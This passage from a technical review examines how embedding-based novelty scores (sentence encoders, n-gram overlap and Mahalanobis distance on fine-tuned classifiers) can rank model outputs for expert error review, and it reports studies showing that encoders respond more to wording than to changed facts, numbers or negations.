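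*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a newer and larger encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, using the cosine novelty score with the source documents as the reference set. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of false answers, the score also flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that read the same answers, caught 67% of the false ones and flagged 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha estimates that a score combining embeddings with two other measures would still flag about 78% of faithful answers if it were set to catch 67% of the false ones. The combined score did separate false answers from faithful ones perfectly when the false answers were answers to other questions.

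These results seem to conflict with one of Marín's results, an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine on HaluEval. The choice of reference texts may explain much of the difference. Marín compared each answer with its question, while Sinha compared answers with the source documents, and a false answer can stray from the question but still reuse the documents' wording. The two also used different encoders and different measures of success.

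In a review queue, a new error on a familiar subject may get a low novelty score because correct answers about that subject are already in the reference set. An encoder is better suited to finding outputs on subjects that reviewers have not seen.

### Why people use them anyway

A sentence encoder needs only the text, so a reviewer can score outputs from a model whose weights and hidden states are unavailable, such as one offered only through a paid interface. Outputs from several models, and from people, share one embedding space, so a single reference set can serve for all of them. An error that experts have already seen from one model can then count as familiar when another model makes it. The embeddings stay valid when a developer updates the policy model, but every text has to be embedded again if someone replaces the encoder.

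Embeddings take little storage. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so a million outputs fit into 3 gigabytes, and a reference set of a few thousand reviewed outputs needs far less. EmbeddingGemma 2 also lets users keep only the first 128 numbers, which cuts the storage for a million outputs to half a gigabyte but reduces quality somewhat.

### A full system: novelty against a pretraining corpus

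Davydov and colleagues show what the approach looks like at the largest scale. They turned their formula for novelty into a working system, which they presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML conference. It works as follows:

1. Cut the pretraining corpus into passages of 512 tokens, embed each one with GIST, an encoder trained by the GISTEmbed method, and store the embeddings in a searchable index.
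2. Embed the output and retrieve the 100 passages with the highest cosine.
3. Split the output and these passages into pieces of k tokens, with k between 50 and 500. Compare them using ColBERTv2, and keep the highest score for each piece of the output.
4. Divide that score by the median score of human-written texts from a matching domain, cut to the same length.

ColBERTv2 is slower than GIST but more precise. It keeps a vector for every token, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text and adds up the similarities. Its top-ranked passage was usually among the first 20 of the 100 that GIST retrieved and rarely among the last ten, so retrieving more would have changed little.

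The last step gives a calibrated similarity:

calibrated similarity = highest ColBERTv2 score / median score of human text at length k

Davydov and colleagues divide each raw score by the human median for its domain and length, so a piece of an output that scores 18 against a median of 20 gets 0.9. A value of 1 means that the piece is as close to the training data as typical human writing, and lower values mean more novelty. They added this step because human texts that were absent from the corpus still got raw scores that varied with length and domain. The step doesn't change the ranking of pieces within one domain and length, but it matters when a queue mixes short answers with long ones, or medicine with mathematics.

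Davydov and colleagues applied the system to two generations of the small SmolLM models, in sizes of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each size before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests.

Novelty depended strongly on the domain. Most correct solutions to school mathematics problems scored close to 1, since there are few ways to write out the same calculation. Rewritten texts were more novel, and answers to TruthfulQA were the most novel. A single threshold on raw scores would therefore tend to fill a mixed queue with outputs from open-ended tasks, whether or not reviewers need to see them.

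When the models wrote without any context, longer pieces were more novel, except in the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models at 450 and 500 tokens. When the models continued 1,000 tokens of human text, SmolLM's novelty score stayed near 1 and SmolLM2's was slightly lower. Davydov and colleagues conclude that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than earlier counts of matching word sequences had suggested. They also found that the smaller SmolLM2 models produced more novel text than the larger ones, and that instruction tuning raised novelty on the benchmark tasks.

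The choice of human text affected some of these comparisons. With a second set of approved TruthfulQA answers as the baseline, the instruction-tuned models still scored as more novel than the untuned ones, but the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models swapped ranks.

#### Is the score stable when style changes?

Davydov and colleagues say that their scores are stable under the style changes from instruction tuning, and that the rise in novelty is a change in content. To support this, they compared answers from models before and after tuning, but tuning changes both style and content. In their example about swallowing gum, the answer before tuning is that it is harmless, while the answer after tuning is a warning about a blockage. They did not reword an answer without changing its content and score both versions.

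By contrast, in another of their examples, two SmolLM2 models solved a problem about a car in the slow lane with the same two calculations and nearly the same sentences. One wrote that the car "traveled" at 30 "miles per hour", the other that it "is traveling" at 30 "miles/hour". The calibrated similarities were 1.31 and 0.73, so one solution counted as less novel than human writing and the other as more novel. The score was unstable even though the two solutions are close to a controlled paraphrase, but this is only one pair.

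They also asked a person which of two correct TruthfulQA answers was more novel or creative, without saying which model wrote each. The person agreed with the score on 83% of 149 pairs. Each pair again had one answer from an untuned model and one from a tuned model, so a preference for fuller answers could explain much of the agreement. The result supports using the score as a rough guide to what people find novel, but it doesn't separate the effect of style from that of content.

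### Novelty of word sequences

The main alternative to embeddings is to count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures originality as the share of an output's n-grams that never appear in the model's training data. It uses n from 4 to 6, because shorter sequences almost always appear in the data and longer ones almost never do.

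The problem with 4-gram overlap is that a thorough paraphrase always gets the maximum novelty score of 1. In the medical example, Output A gets this score because it rewords the old mistake without sharing any 4-gram with the familiar answer. Output B differs from that answer only in the name of the drug, which changes four of its seven 4-grams, so it scores 0.57. An encoder may place Output A near the familiar answer, because it is trained to match texts that share a meaning but few words.

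Rare word sequences can also be nonsense. Padmakumar and colleagues found that making a model's word choices more random kept raising its n-gram originality, but eventually lowered the quality of its writing. They therefore take the harmonic mean of originality and a quality score from a language model, which is low if either score is low. For example, an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 give 0.18.

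In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely. Half of the passages in the main study came from *New Yorker* stories and half from the open models OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers gave 7,542 ratings of short expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense alone, fitted its context and was novel. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not judged creative by any writer.

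The 91% is weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems, because the writers rated only about 7% of all expressions as novel. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But about 24% of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, so a filter on word sequences would miss many of them. In the OLMo models' text, but not in the human text, expressions with higher n-gram novelty also tended to fit the context less well.

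Someone looking for errors might want to see a nonsensical expression, such as the whisper that embarrassed the chairs, because it may be a new kind of failure. The study is good evidence that rare wording is a poor measure of creativity, but it did not test whether rare wording helps reviewers find mistakes.

### Why cosines from different encoders cannot be compared

Many encoders give even unrelated texts cosines in a narrow band near the top of the range from −1 to 1. The contrastive loss allows this because adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the numerator and denominator of the fraction in the loss by the same factor, which leaves the loss unchanged. The band can be narrower when the temperature τ is lower. With τ = 0.01, a match whose cosine is 0.05 higher than a negative's has a term exp(5), or about 148, times as large. With τ = 0.1, the same ratio requires a difference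 of 0.5.

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six common encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their raw values differed greatly:

| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% |
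| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% |

The sixth encoder, paraphrase-mpnet, had a similar share of pairs above 0.8 to all-MiniLM. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A novelty score of 0.2, which is one minus that cosine, could therefore mean a close paraphrase or a barely related text.

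The same problem appears in software. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) found that a single cosine threshold would produce many false matches with some models and miss many true ones with others, so it sets a separate threshold for each model.

Some newer encoders are trained to use more of the cosine range. Schechter Vera and colleagues penalise the squared cosine between random texts, which pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts towards right angles. They also add penalties that make absolute scores more meaningful. This should help with thresholds, but it does not put different encoders on the same scale.

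Tacheny's remedy is to keep the embeddings and fit, for each encoder, an increasing function that converts cosines to human ratings. Among pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders. With the same threshold on the converted values, the share ranged from 79% to 86%. The converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, although the encoders still agreed with one another about as well as before. A team that wants such a scale for model errors would need experts to rate whether pairs of outputs contain the same error.

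Ranking outputs with one encoder does not require this conversion, because an increasing function does not change the order. To compare scores from two encoders without human ratings, one can measure how far each familiar output lies from the rest of the reference set and report the share of those distances that the new output's distance exceeds. Both scores are then on a scale from 0 to 1.

Neither method removes real differences in how encoders rank items. When Tacheny used encoders to rank two sentence pairs by similarity, two encoders produced opposite rankings in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on the encoders. If one encoder ranks Output A above Output B and another does the reverse, rescaling cannot determine which output a reviewer should read first.

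## How far sentence encoders respond to wording rather than content

A reviewer looking for new mistakes needs embeddings that change more when the mistake changes than when only the wording changes. A novelty score built on a sentence encoder can fail to meet this need in two ways, which have different consequences and require different tests.

A false alarm is a familiar mistake that gets a high novelty score because its wording is new, so an expert spends time on it again. One can test for false alarms by rewording a checked output without changing any facts, then scoring the new version. If the reworded versions score about as high as outputs with new mistakes, the score reflects the wording.

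A miss is a new mistake that gets a low score because its wording is familiar, so it may be too far down the queue for anyone to read. One can test for misses by changing a fact in one copy of a checked output, making a harmless edit of the same size in another copy, and comparing the scores. If the changed fact raises the score no more than the harmless edit does, the score cannot detect that kind of mistake.

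Almost any edit moves a sentence's embedding a little, so the effect of changing the meaning needs to be compared with the effect of a harmless edit. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the SONAR encoder and a long sentence about grants. Adding "very well", so that funding "may very well be available", gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than adding the two words did.

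Adding rewordings of known mistakes to the reference set reduces false alarms but cannot correct misses, because with a nearest-neighbour distance, each added text either lowers an output's score or leaves it unchanged.

### Rewrites against near-copies

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compares changes in wording with changes in content. Its benchmark, FOF-Bench, has 83,263 triplets built from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short everyday stories and passages from logic tests. Each triplet contains an original text and two versions written by a language model. One is a rewrite that should keep every fact but may change the style, length and sentence structure. The other is a near-copy with one fact or logical relation altered, such as a name, a number, a cause or the order of events. For example, one original describes calculations about charged particles near a magnesium surface,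 and its near-copy replaces "magnesium" with "beryllium".

The encoder was F2LLM-v2-80M, an 80-million-parameter model. In 99.58% of the 8,327 triplets that Adeola held back for testing, it placed the near-copy with a changed fact closer to the original than the rewrite. The mean cosine with the original was 0.9919 for near-copies and 0.8269 for rewrites. With the original as the only reference text, the mean novelty scores are 0.008 for near-copies and 0.173 for rewrites, so the average rewrite scores about 21 times as high as the average near-copy.

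Such scores can cause false alarms, misses or both, depending on the cutoff above which reviewers read an output. With a cutoff of 0.1, they would read the average rewrite, which is a false alarm, and skip the average near-copy, which is a miss. They would skip both with a cutoff of 0.2, leaving only the miss, and read both with a cutoff of 0.005, leaving only the false alarm.

### The length of the rewrites

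The rewrites differ from the originals in length as well as wording. They average 574 words, while the originals and the near-copies both average 116. The extra length might give a rewrite an embedding far from the original's even if its wording were otherwise similar.

Adeola tested the effect of length by sorting the triplets by how much the rewrite had expanded. The margin (the rewrite's cosine minus the near-copy's) averaged −0.119 in the quarter with the least expansion and −0.217 in the quarter with the most. Length therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it, since the near-copies had much higher cosines than the rewrites even in the quarter with the least expansion. However, that quarter includes rewrites up to about 3.5 times as long as the original, so the benchmark does not show what happens at equal length.

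About 17% of the rewrites were too long for the encoder, which cut off their ends. Nobody checked by hand whether the language model had kept to the facts. In the magnesium example, it added "highly detailed" to the description of the work and "comprehensive" to that of the calculations. Some of the distance may reflect such additions, so the 99.58% is better evidence that near-copies get very low scores than that faithful rewordings get high ones.

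Frank and Afli had three raters judge 100 rewritten texts for each type of change. The raters gave paraphrases an average of 4.07 out of 5 for quality and changes of style 3.95. These ratings were only weakly related to how far the embeddings moved, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 for most types of change. The embeddings moved substantially even for rewrites that the raters considered faithful. The encoder was from Jina AI, so the sensitivity to wording is not peculiar to F2LLM. Larger models are sensitive too. In three families of encoders, including F2LLM, larger models scored higher overall, but rewriting and translating the test texts still lowered the scores of most of them by about five points.

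### When content outweighs wording

Adeola also ran the base encoder on DiSC, a collection that contains each text in several styles. The result looks like the opposite of the FOF-Bench result. In 99.87% of cases, the encoder placed a text closer to the same content in another style than to different content. When Adeola retrieved each text's nearest neighbours from the whole collection, 98.84% came from the same source.

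Both results can hold because a change in wording can outweigh a small difference in content but not a large one. As a simplification, suppose that distance from the original text is the sum of a part for wording and a part for content. A complete rewording adds 0.17, one changed fact adds 0.01 and a new subject adds 0.60. A near-copy with one changed fact is then closer to the original, at 0.01, than a faithful rewrite, at 0.17. A text on a new subject is farther away than both, at 0.60 in the original style and 0.77 in a new one.

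The DiSC comparison was also easier in that the text with different content was in a different style too, so similar wording gave it no advantage. A harder test would have compared the same content in a new style with different content in the original style.

A review queue sorted using an encoder like this one would tend to put outputs on new subjects first, reworded familiar mistakes second, and new mistakes in familiar wording last.

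### Training an encoder to respond to facts

Training can at least partly reverse this preference. Adeola created the encoder FOF-80M by fine-tuning the base encoder on 66,610 of the triplets with a contrastive loss. For each original, the rewrite was the match, and the altered near-copy was one of the negatives.

| Measure | Base encoder | FOF-80M |
|---|---|---|
| FOF-Bench: rewrite closer than near-copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
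| FOF-Bench: mean cosine with rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| FOF-Bench: mean cosine with near-copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| DiSC: same content closer than different content | 99.87% | 98.93% |
| DiSC: nearest neighbours from the right source | 98.84% | 88.36% |
| Classifying how two sentences are logically related | 71.07% | 52.91% |
| Correlation with experts' ratings of summaries' consistency | 0.206 | 0.020 |

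The margin improved in 98.5% of the test triplets, and its average rose from −0.165 to +0.033. Yet the near-copy was still closer in about seven of ten triplets. An average can be positive when most cases are negative, just as three margins of +0.17 and seven of −0.03 average +0.03. Individual cases matter more than the average for a novelty score, because each is an output that a reviewer may or may not read.

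After fine-tuning, the margin hardly depended on the length of the rewrite. But near-copies were always about as long as the original and rewrites were usually longer, so FOF-80M may have learned partly to recognise the padded style of the rewrites. Of the rewrites that the encoder had to cut short, 22.9% were in the right order, compared with 30.2% of the rest.

The improvement came with two drawbacks. FOF-80M gives high cosines to many pairs of texts, including unrelated ones, which makes it harder to find the right source in a large collection. It also became much worse at judging pairs in which one text contains only part of the other's information. The logic test uses SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A person is reaching up" follows from "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" but leaves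 out the shirt. The rewrites in training were meant to keep every fact, so fine-tuning taught the encoder to treat missing information as a difference.

The same happened with summaries. Experts gave one summary of a football article full marks for consistency, but its cosine with the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after fine-tuning. Another summary named the right footballers and club but made false claims about one of the players. Experts gave it 2 out of 5, and its cosine rose from 0.41 to 0.89. In a review queue, a drop like the first would cause false alarms for short answers that leave out harmless details, and a rise like the second would cause reviewers to miss answers that name the right drugs but get the relation between them wrong.

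### How much style a semantic encoder retains

An encoder could produce false alarms only if its embeddings contain information about style. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) measured how much style information embeddings contain using *STEB*, a benchmark of 96 datasets. They tested 40 models, including general-purpose encoders and models trained specifically to represent style.

In one task, a linear classifier read features such as the frequency of a part of speech from frozen embeddings. Each feature had five levels, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The classifier reached 49% accuracy with the encoder E5-large-v2, 46% with all-mpnet-base-v2, 43% with the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 58% with the best style model. On selected pairs of texts, cosine similarity distinguished the same author from different authors with an AUROC of 0.65 for E5-large-v2, 0.64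 for all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.53 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 0.73 for the best style model. General-purpose encoders therefore retain style information, but less than models designed for it.

In another task, models had to choose the text that matched a given text in style, while another candidate matched it only in topic. The simplest version has two candidates, so guessing would score 50%. The three encoders averaged between 15% and 23%, so they usually chose the topic match instead. The best style model reached 44%. This agrees with the DiSC result, and it is a stricter test because the candidate with the wrong topic had the matching style.

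A language model's vectors already contain some information about style before developers train the model as a sentence encoder. In *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025) trained a simple classifier on vectors from BERT without changing BERT. The classifier distinguished formal from informal sentences with 88% accuracy and Shakespeare's English from modern English with 86%.

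*STEB* computes its AUROCs from plain cosines, so they may understate how strongly style would affect a Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies small departures from a uniform style.

### Negation when the amount of rewording is equal

FOF-Bench cannot show whether an encoder responds to a changed fact at all, because the altered text always shares far more words with the original than the rewrite does. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the effects of wording and meaning. Each original instruction had variants with the same meaning and with the opposite meaning, both in close and in distant wording. Frias measured word overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either.

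People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In this study, such reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and such restatements about 0.06. Frias found that these reversals moved the embedding less than the restatements in all 180 comparisons, across nine encoder set-ups and 20 originals. The restatements moved it between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far.

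When overlap in wording was held equal, the pattern mostly changed direction, and reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. At an overlap of about 0.72, the encoder bge distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.90 on one task and 0.79 on another. So good encoders are sensitive to reversals, but natural rewording moves the embedding much further. The set-up from a working product performed close to chance even with equal overlap. The samples were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, and one person labelled them.

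A high AUROC at equal word overlap does not carry over to a review queue, because a queue mixes near-copies with complete rewordings. The best cosine threshold for separating same from opposite meanings differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between texts with similar wording and texts with very different wording, and a single ranking by distance cannot adjust for that difference.

The working product checked whether an edited instruction still meant the same thing. It flagged an edit when the cosine between the embeddings of the original and edited versions fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them because the lowest cosine was 0.83. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness gave a cosine of 0.96.

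Two other kinds of edit gave worse results than negation. On two sets of edits, the AUROC for telling changed meanings from faithful rewordings was about 0.43 and 0.44 for negation, 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities or units, and 0 and 0.13 for changes such as "must" to "should". The values far below 0.5 for the last two kinds mean that the altered instructions almost always lay closer to the original than the faithful rewordings did. There were only 15 faithful rewordings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

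*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise compared negations with edits that keep the meaning, and found that only some encoders separated the two. A team therefore cannot assume that an encoder detects negation just because another one does.

### Numbers

Quantities matter more than most details in medical answers, and encoders represent them poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers gave a stake of 20% or 5%. On average across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing numbers, the right answer lay closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

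Larger encoders did better with some formats. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 71% when the numbers were single digits followed by the word "percentage", and NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8. But no encoder exceeded 54% on three-digit whole numbers, such as a dose of 100, possibly because encoders often split longer numbers into several tokens. Writing the numbers out in words helped only slightly.

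This test is harder than a novelty score requires, because choosing the right answer depends on recognising that 20 is greater than 15, while a novelty score only needs the embedding to change when the number does. A second experiment by Deng, Duan and colleagues is more relevant. They inserted every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder's stake and compared the embeddings for neighbouring numbers. Almost all the cosines were close to 1. When they embedded the numbers alone, the cosines were lower and more varied. In the full sentence, the surrounding words determined most of the embedding and the number contributed little.

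None of these experiments changed a unit while keeping the number the same. The quantity edits in Frias's test included units, and they were among the changes the product handled worst.

### Swapped roles and reordered words

Reordering the words in a sentence can change its meaning. "Stop the aspirin before starting the warfarin" and "Stop the warfarin before starting the aspirin" have a Jaccard overlap of 1. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) tested 19 encoders on PAWS-X, a collection of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, only some of which have the same meaning. Pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings had equal word overlap, so counting shared words could not distinguish them. Most encoders reached an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. E5-Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, reached only 0.61.

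The difference in meaning is much easier to detect when one network reads both sentences together. A linear classifier on the hidden states of ordinary language models reached 0.90 to 0.96 in this setting. A novelty score based on stored embeddings lacks this advantage, because the encoder processes each text separately and the distance formula only compares the resulting embeddings.

Deng also fine-tuned three small encoders on such pairs, and they reached 0.87 to 0.93. As with FOF-80M, performance on other tasks declined. The encoders' rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, and they became worse at recognising duplicate questions from another dataset.

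In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used triplets like Adeola's, but with short texts and two much larger encoders, of 8 and 12 billion parameters. An encoder succeeded on a triplet if it placed the original and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to a third text with similar wording but a different meaning. When the third text had a different name, both encoders succeeded almost every time. For example, they placed "Justin Fleming was originally from" closer to "Justin Fleming was native to" than to "Andrew Durante is originally from".

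The encoders did much worse on image captions in which only a property, a relation or the roles of two objects had changed. For example, one caption describes a child who "holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", and the other a child who "looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The near-total failure on FOF-Bench is not a general rule for encoders, since they succeeded in some cases. In those cases, though, the name made up a large part of a very short text, and the paraphrase kept most of the other words too.

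In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) used translations to remove the advantage of shared wording. An encoder had to place a translated sentence closer to its English original than to an altered version of that original. Encoders detected negation most easily. They had more trouble with swapped roles, words replaced by their opposites, such as "good" by "bad", and words replaced by broader ones, such as "penguin" by "bird".

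LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, was right in 88% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. In the Qwen3-Embedding family, accuracy rose from 69% with 0.6 billion parameters to 80% with 8 billion, still below the much smaller LaBSE. The training pairs seem to have mattered more than size. These averages cover many languages with little training data, so they probably understate the encoders' accuracy in English.

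Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although the altered version still differed in only one sentence. Many outputs in a review queue are at least a paragraph long, so tests on single sentences may overstate accuracy on them.

### What to expect for Outputs A and B

Output B has a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 with the familiar overdose answer, and Output A has an overlap of 0.09. These values are close to those Frias found for natural reversals and restatements, so the outputs are typical of cases where wording tends to outweigh meaning. A will probably get a higher novelty score than B, which would rank the known mistake above the new one.

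This pair is easier than the average triplet in FOF-Bench, however. Output A is about as long as the familiar answer, so length adds little to its distance. The changed fact is a drug name, and large encoders handled changed names well in short texts. The name is also one word in ten, while a changed name in FOF-Bench might be one word in more than a hundred. A large encoder might therefore rank B first. The same drug swap would be much harder to detect in the middle of a long discharge letter.

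The ranking would be less likely to be correct if the new mistake were in a number. Suppose an output repeats the familiar answer but says "ten times a day" instead of "once a day". The subject, the drug and almost all the words stay the same, and changing a quantity often alters an encoder's representation only slightly. The output would probably rank below Output A, and perhaps below harmless rewordings of answers that experts have already checked.

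## Features of fine-tuned classifiers

A sentence encoder often misses a changed dose because little in its training depended on doses. A team can choose what the training rewards by fine-tuning a classifier on its own labels and measuring novelty in the classifier's space:

1. Experts label checked outputs by type of error, for example "wrong unit", "missing warning" or "no error".
2. Developers take a pretrained network such as RoBERTa, add a final layer that gives each label a score, and train the whole network to give the correct label the highest score.
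3. They run every checked output through the trained network and record z, the vector that enters the final layer.
4. They score a new output by its Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the nearest label's mean, with one covariance matrix for all labels.

The label of the nearest mean is also a guess at which known error the output contains. Recent detectors still build on this method. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a term for how much the distances to the classes vary, because a familiar item tends to lie close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances vary more than a new item's.

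### What the training does to the space

The final layer computes a score for each label k:

sₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

Training sets the vector wₖ and the number bₖ. The choice between two labels depends only on the difference between their scores, (w₁ − w₂) · z + (b₁ − b₂), which stays the same if z moves at right angles to w₁ − w₂. With ten error types, at most nine independent directions can affect the decision. RoBERTa-base uses vectors of 768 numbers, so at least 759 independent directions do not affect the predicted label.

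Training spreads the classes out along the directions that matter for classification, and it keeps doing so after the classifier has learned to tell them apart. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. With two labels this equals log(1 + e^−m), where m is the correct label's logit minus the other's. An m of 2 already gives the right answer, but raising it to 5 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.007.

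Uppaal and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves classes apart in RoBERTa. Before fine-tuning, the mean embeddings of positive and negative film reviews were less than 1 degree apart. After one pass through the training data, they were 87 degrees apart. With longer training, the embeddings within each class also moved closer together. In a collection of newsgroup posts, the average angle between a post and the mean of its topic was 24 degrees after one pass and 14 degrees after ten.

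In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the differences within each class vanish. In a related problem, the vectors vary along fewer and fewer directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe form of this in models trained on a single domain. A classifier trained on one team's checked outputs can fairly be called such a model.

Feature collapse, in which the network gives new items nearly the same vectors as familiar ones, is a problem for a novelty score. Tight clusters of familiar outputs are not a problem by themselves. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clouds of points in a plane, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network mapped the plane to nearly a line, and a point that had been far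 from both clouds landed on top of one of them.

This distinction may explain a result that seems to favour collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found that stronger neural collapse improved OOD detection but made the network generalise less well. Tighter clusters of familiar items make it easier to detect anything that lands outside them, but they don't help detect new items that land inside.

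If training shrinks a direction without erasing it, the effect depends on the distance formula. Suppose a new error lies 5 from the mean along an axis with a standard deviation of 1, which adds 25 to its MD. If training shrinks this axis a hundredfold for every text, the deviation becomes 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the error still adds 25. But if the designer adds 0.001 to every variance, a common correction for small reference sets, the contribution drops to 0.0025/0.0011, or about 2.3. A shift of 0.05 would also barely change a nearest-neighbour distance if familiar outputs differ by about 1 along other axes.

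Van Amersfoort and colleagues propose constraining the network so that distances between its vectors stay roughly in proportion to distances between the inputs. They tested two methods for distinguishing photographs of house numbers from familiar photographs of objects. The AUROC was higher with the constraint for both methods, at 0.959 versus 0.498 for one and 0.958 versus 0.876 for the other, though the constrained networks also had a different architecture. The constraint might be counterproductive for text. Two answers with different wording are far apart as inputs, so preserving input distances would probably also preserve the differences in wording that a reviewer wants to ignore.

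### New domains and new classes

In 2023, researchers working on text usually fine-tuned a model on the familiar data before measuring distances. To test whether this was necessary, Uppaal and colleagues compared the original RoBERTa with a version fine-tuned for ten passes, using nine pairs of datasets. In seven pairs, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the new texts came from other sources, such as film reviews, image captions or requests to a virtual assistant. On all seven, MD reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 with the original model, compared with 0.945 to 0.981 after ordinary fine-tuning.

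The other two pairs separate a change of domain from a change of class. One pair goes from IMDB film reviews to film reviews in SST-2, which have the same two labels, positive and negative. The other goes from known to unseen topics on a single news website.

| Change | Distance | Untouched RoBERTa | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (IMDB to SST-2) | MD | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| Domain (IMDB to SST-2) | Nearest neighbour | 0.967 | 0.865 |
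| Classes (unseen news topics) | MD | 0.550 | 0.877 |
| Classes (unseen news topics) | Nearest neighbour | 0.816 | 0.925 |

Fine-tuning made a new domain harder to detect and new classes easier to detect. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of each domain form a separate cluster, so reviews from a different collection stand out, but known and unseen news topics overlap in a single cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one cluster per class. A review from SST-2 is still positive or negative, so the classifier's features place it closer to one of the familiar clusters. An article on an unseen topic fits none of the clusters well and is more likely to fall outside them.

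Detection of new domains worsened during training even when the classifier was no longer improving. On the film reviews, the classifier's accuracy was 93.8% after the first pass and 93.9% after the tenth, while the AUROC of MD fell from 0.951 to 0.893. Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early.

The pretrained model's near-perfect result on film reviews before fine-tuning may depend heavily on differences in text length. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, note that IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews only 19. They trained simple classifiers on RoBERTa's embeddings to predict how long a text was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both properties became harder to predict, and the AUROC for detecting the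 other collection fell. Training methods designed to preserve the pretrained features recovered part of the lost AUROC, which supports the view that erasing such features causes the decline.

Chen and colleagues found the same reversal across eight pairs of datasets. Fine-tuning lowered MD's average AUROC from 93.3% to 72.3% on four background shifts and raised it from 74.2% to 88.5% on four semantic shifts.

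The drop in detection of background shifts after fine-tuning is mostly a benefit for a reviewer looking for new errors, although researchers who want to detect every kind of unfamiliar text regard it as a failure. If the labels are error types, fine-tuning should make a known error in a new writing style look more familiar and a new error type look less familiar.

The benefit is incomplete, however. With MD, the fine-tuned model still detected the other collection of film reviews with an AUROC of 0.893, slightly higher than the 0.877 for unseen news topics. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two different classifiers, but it suggests that new styles could still cause many false alarms. With the nearest-neighbour distance, the AUROC was lower for the new collection (0.865) than for the unseen topics (0.925), which is the order a reviewer would want.

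New classes also vary in how easy they are to detect. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the score accepted 95% of familiar texts. In one set of requests to a virtual assistant, MD on fine-tuned features missed about 1% of requests of unseen types. In two sets of news articles, it missed 58% and 64% of articles on unseen topics.

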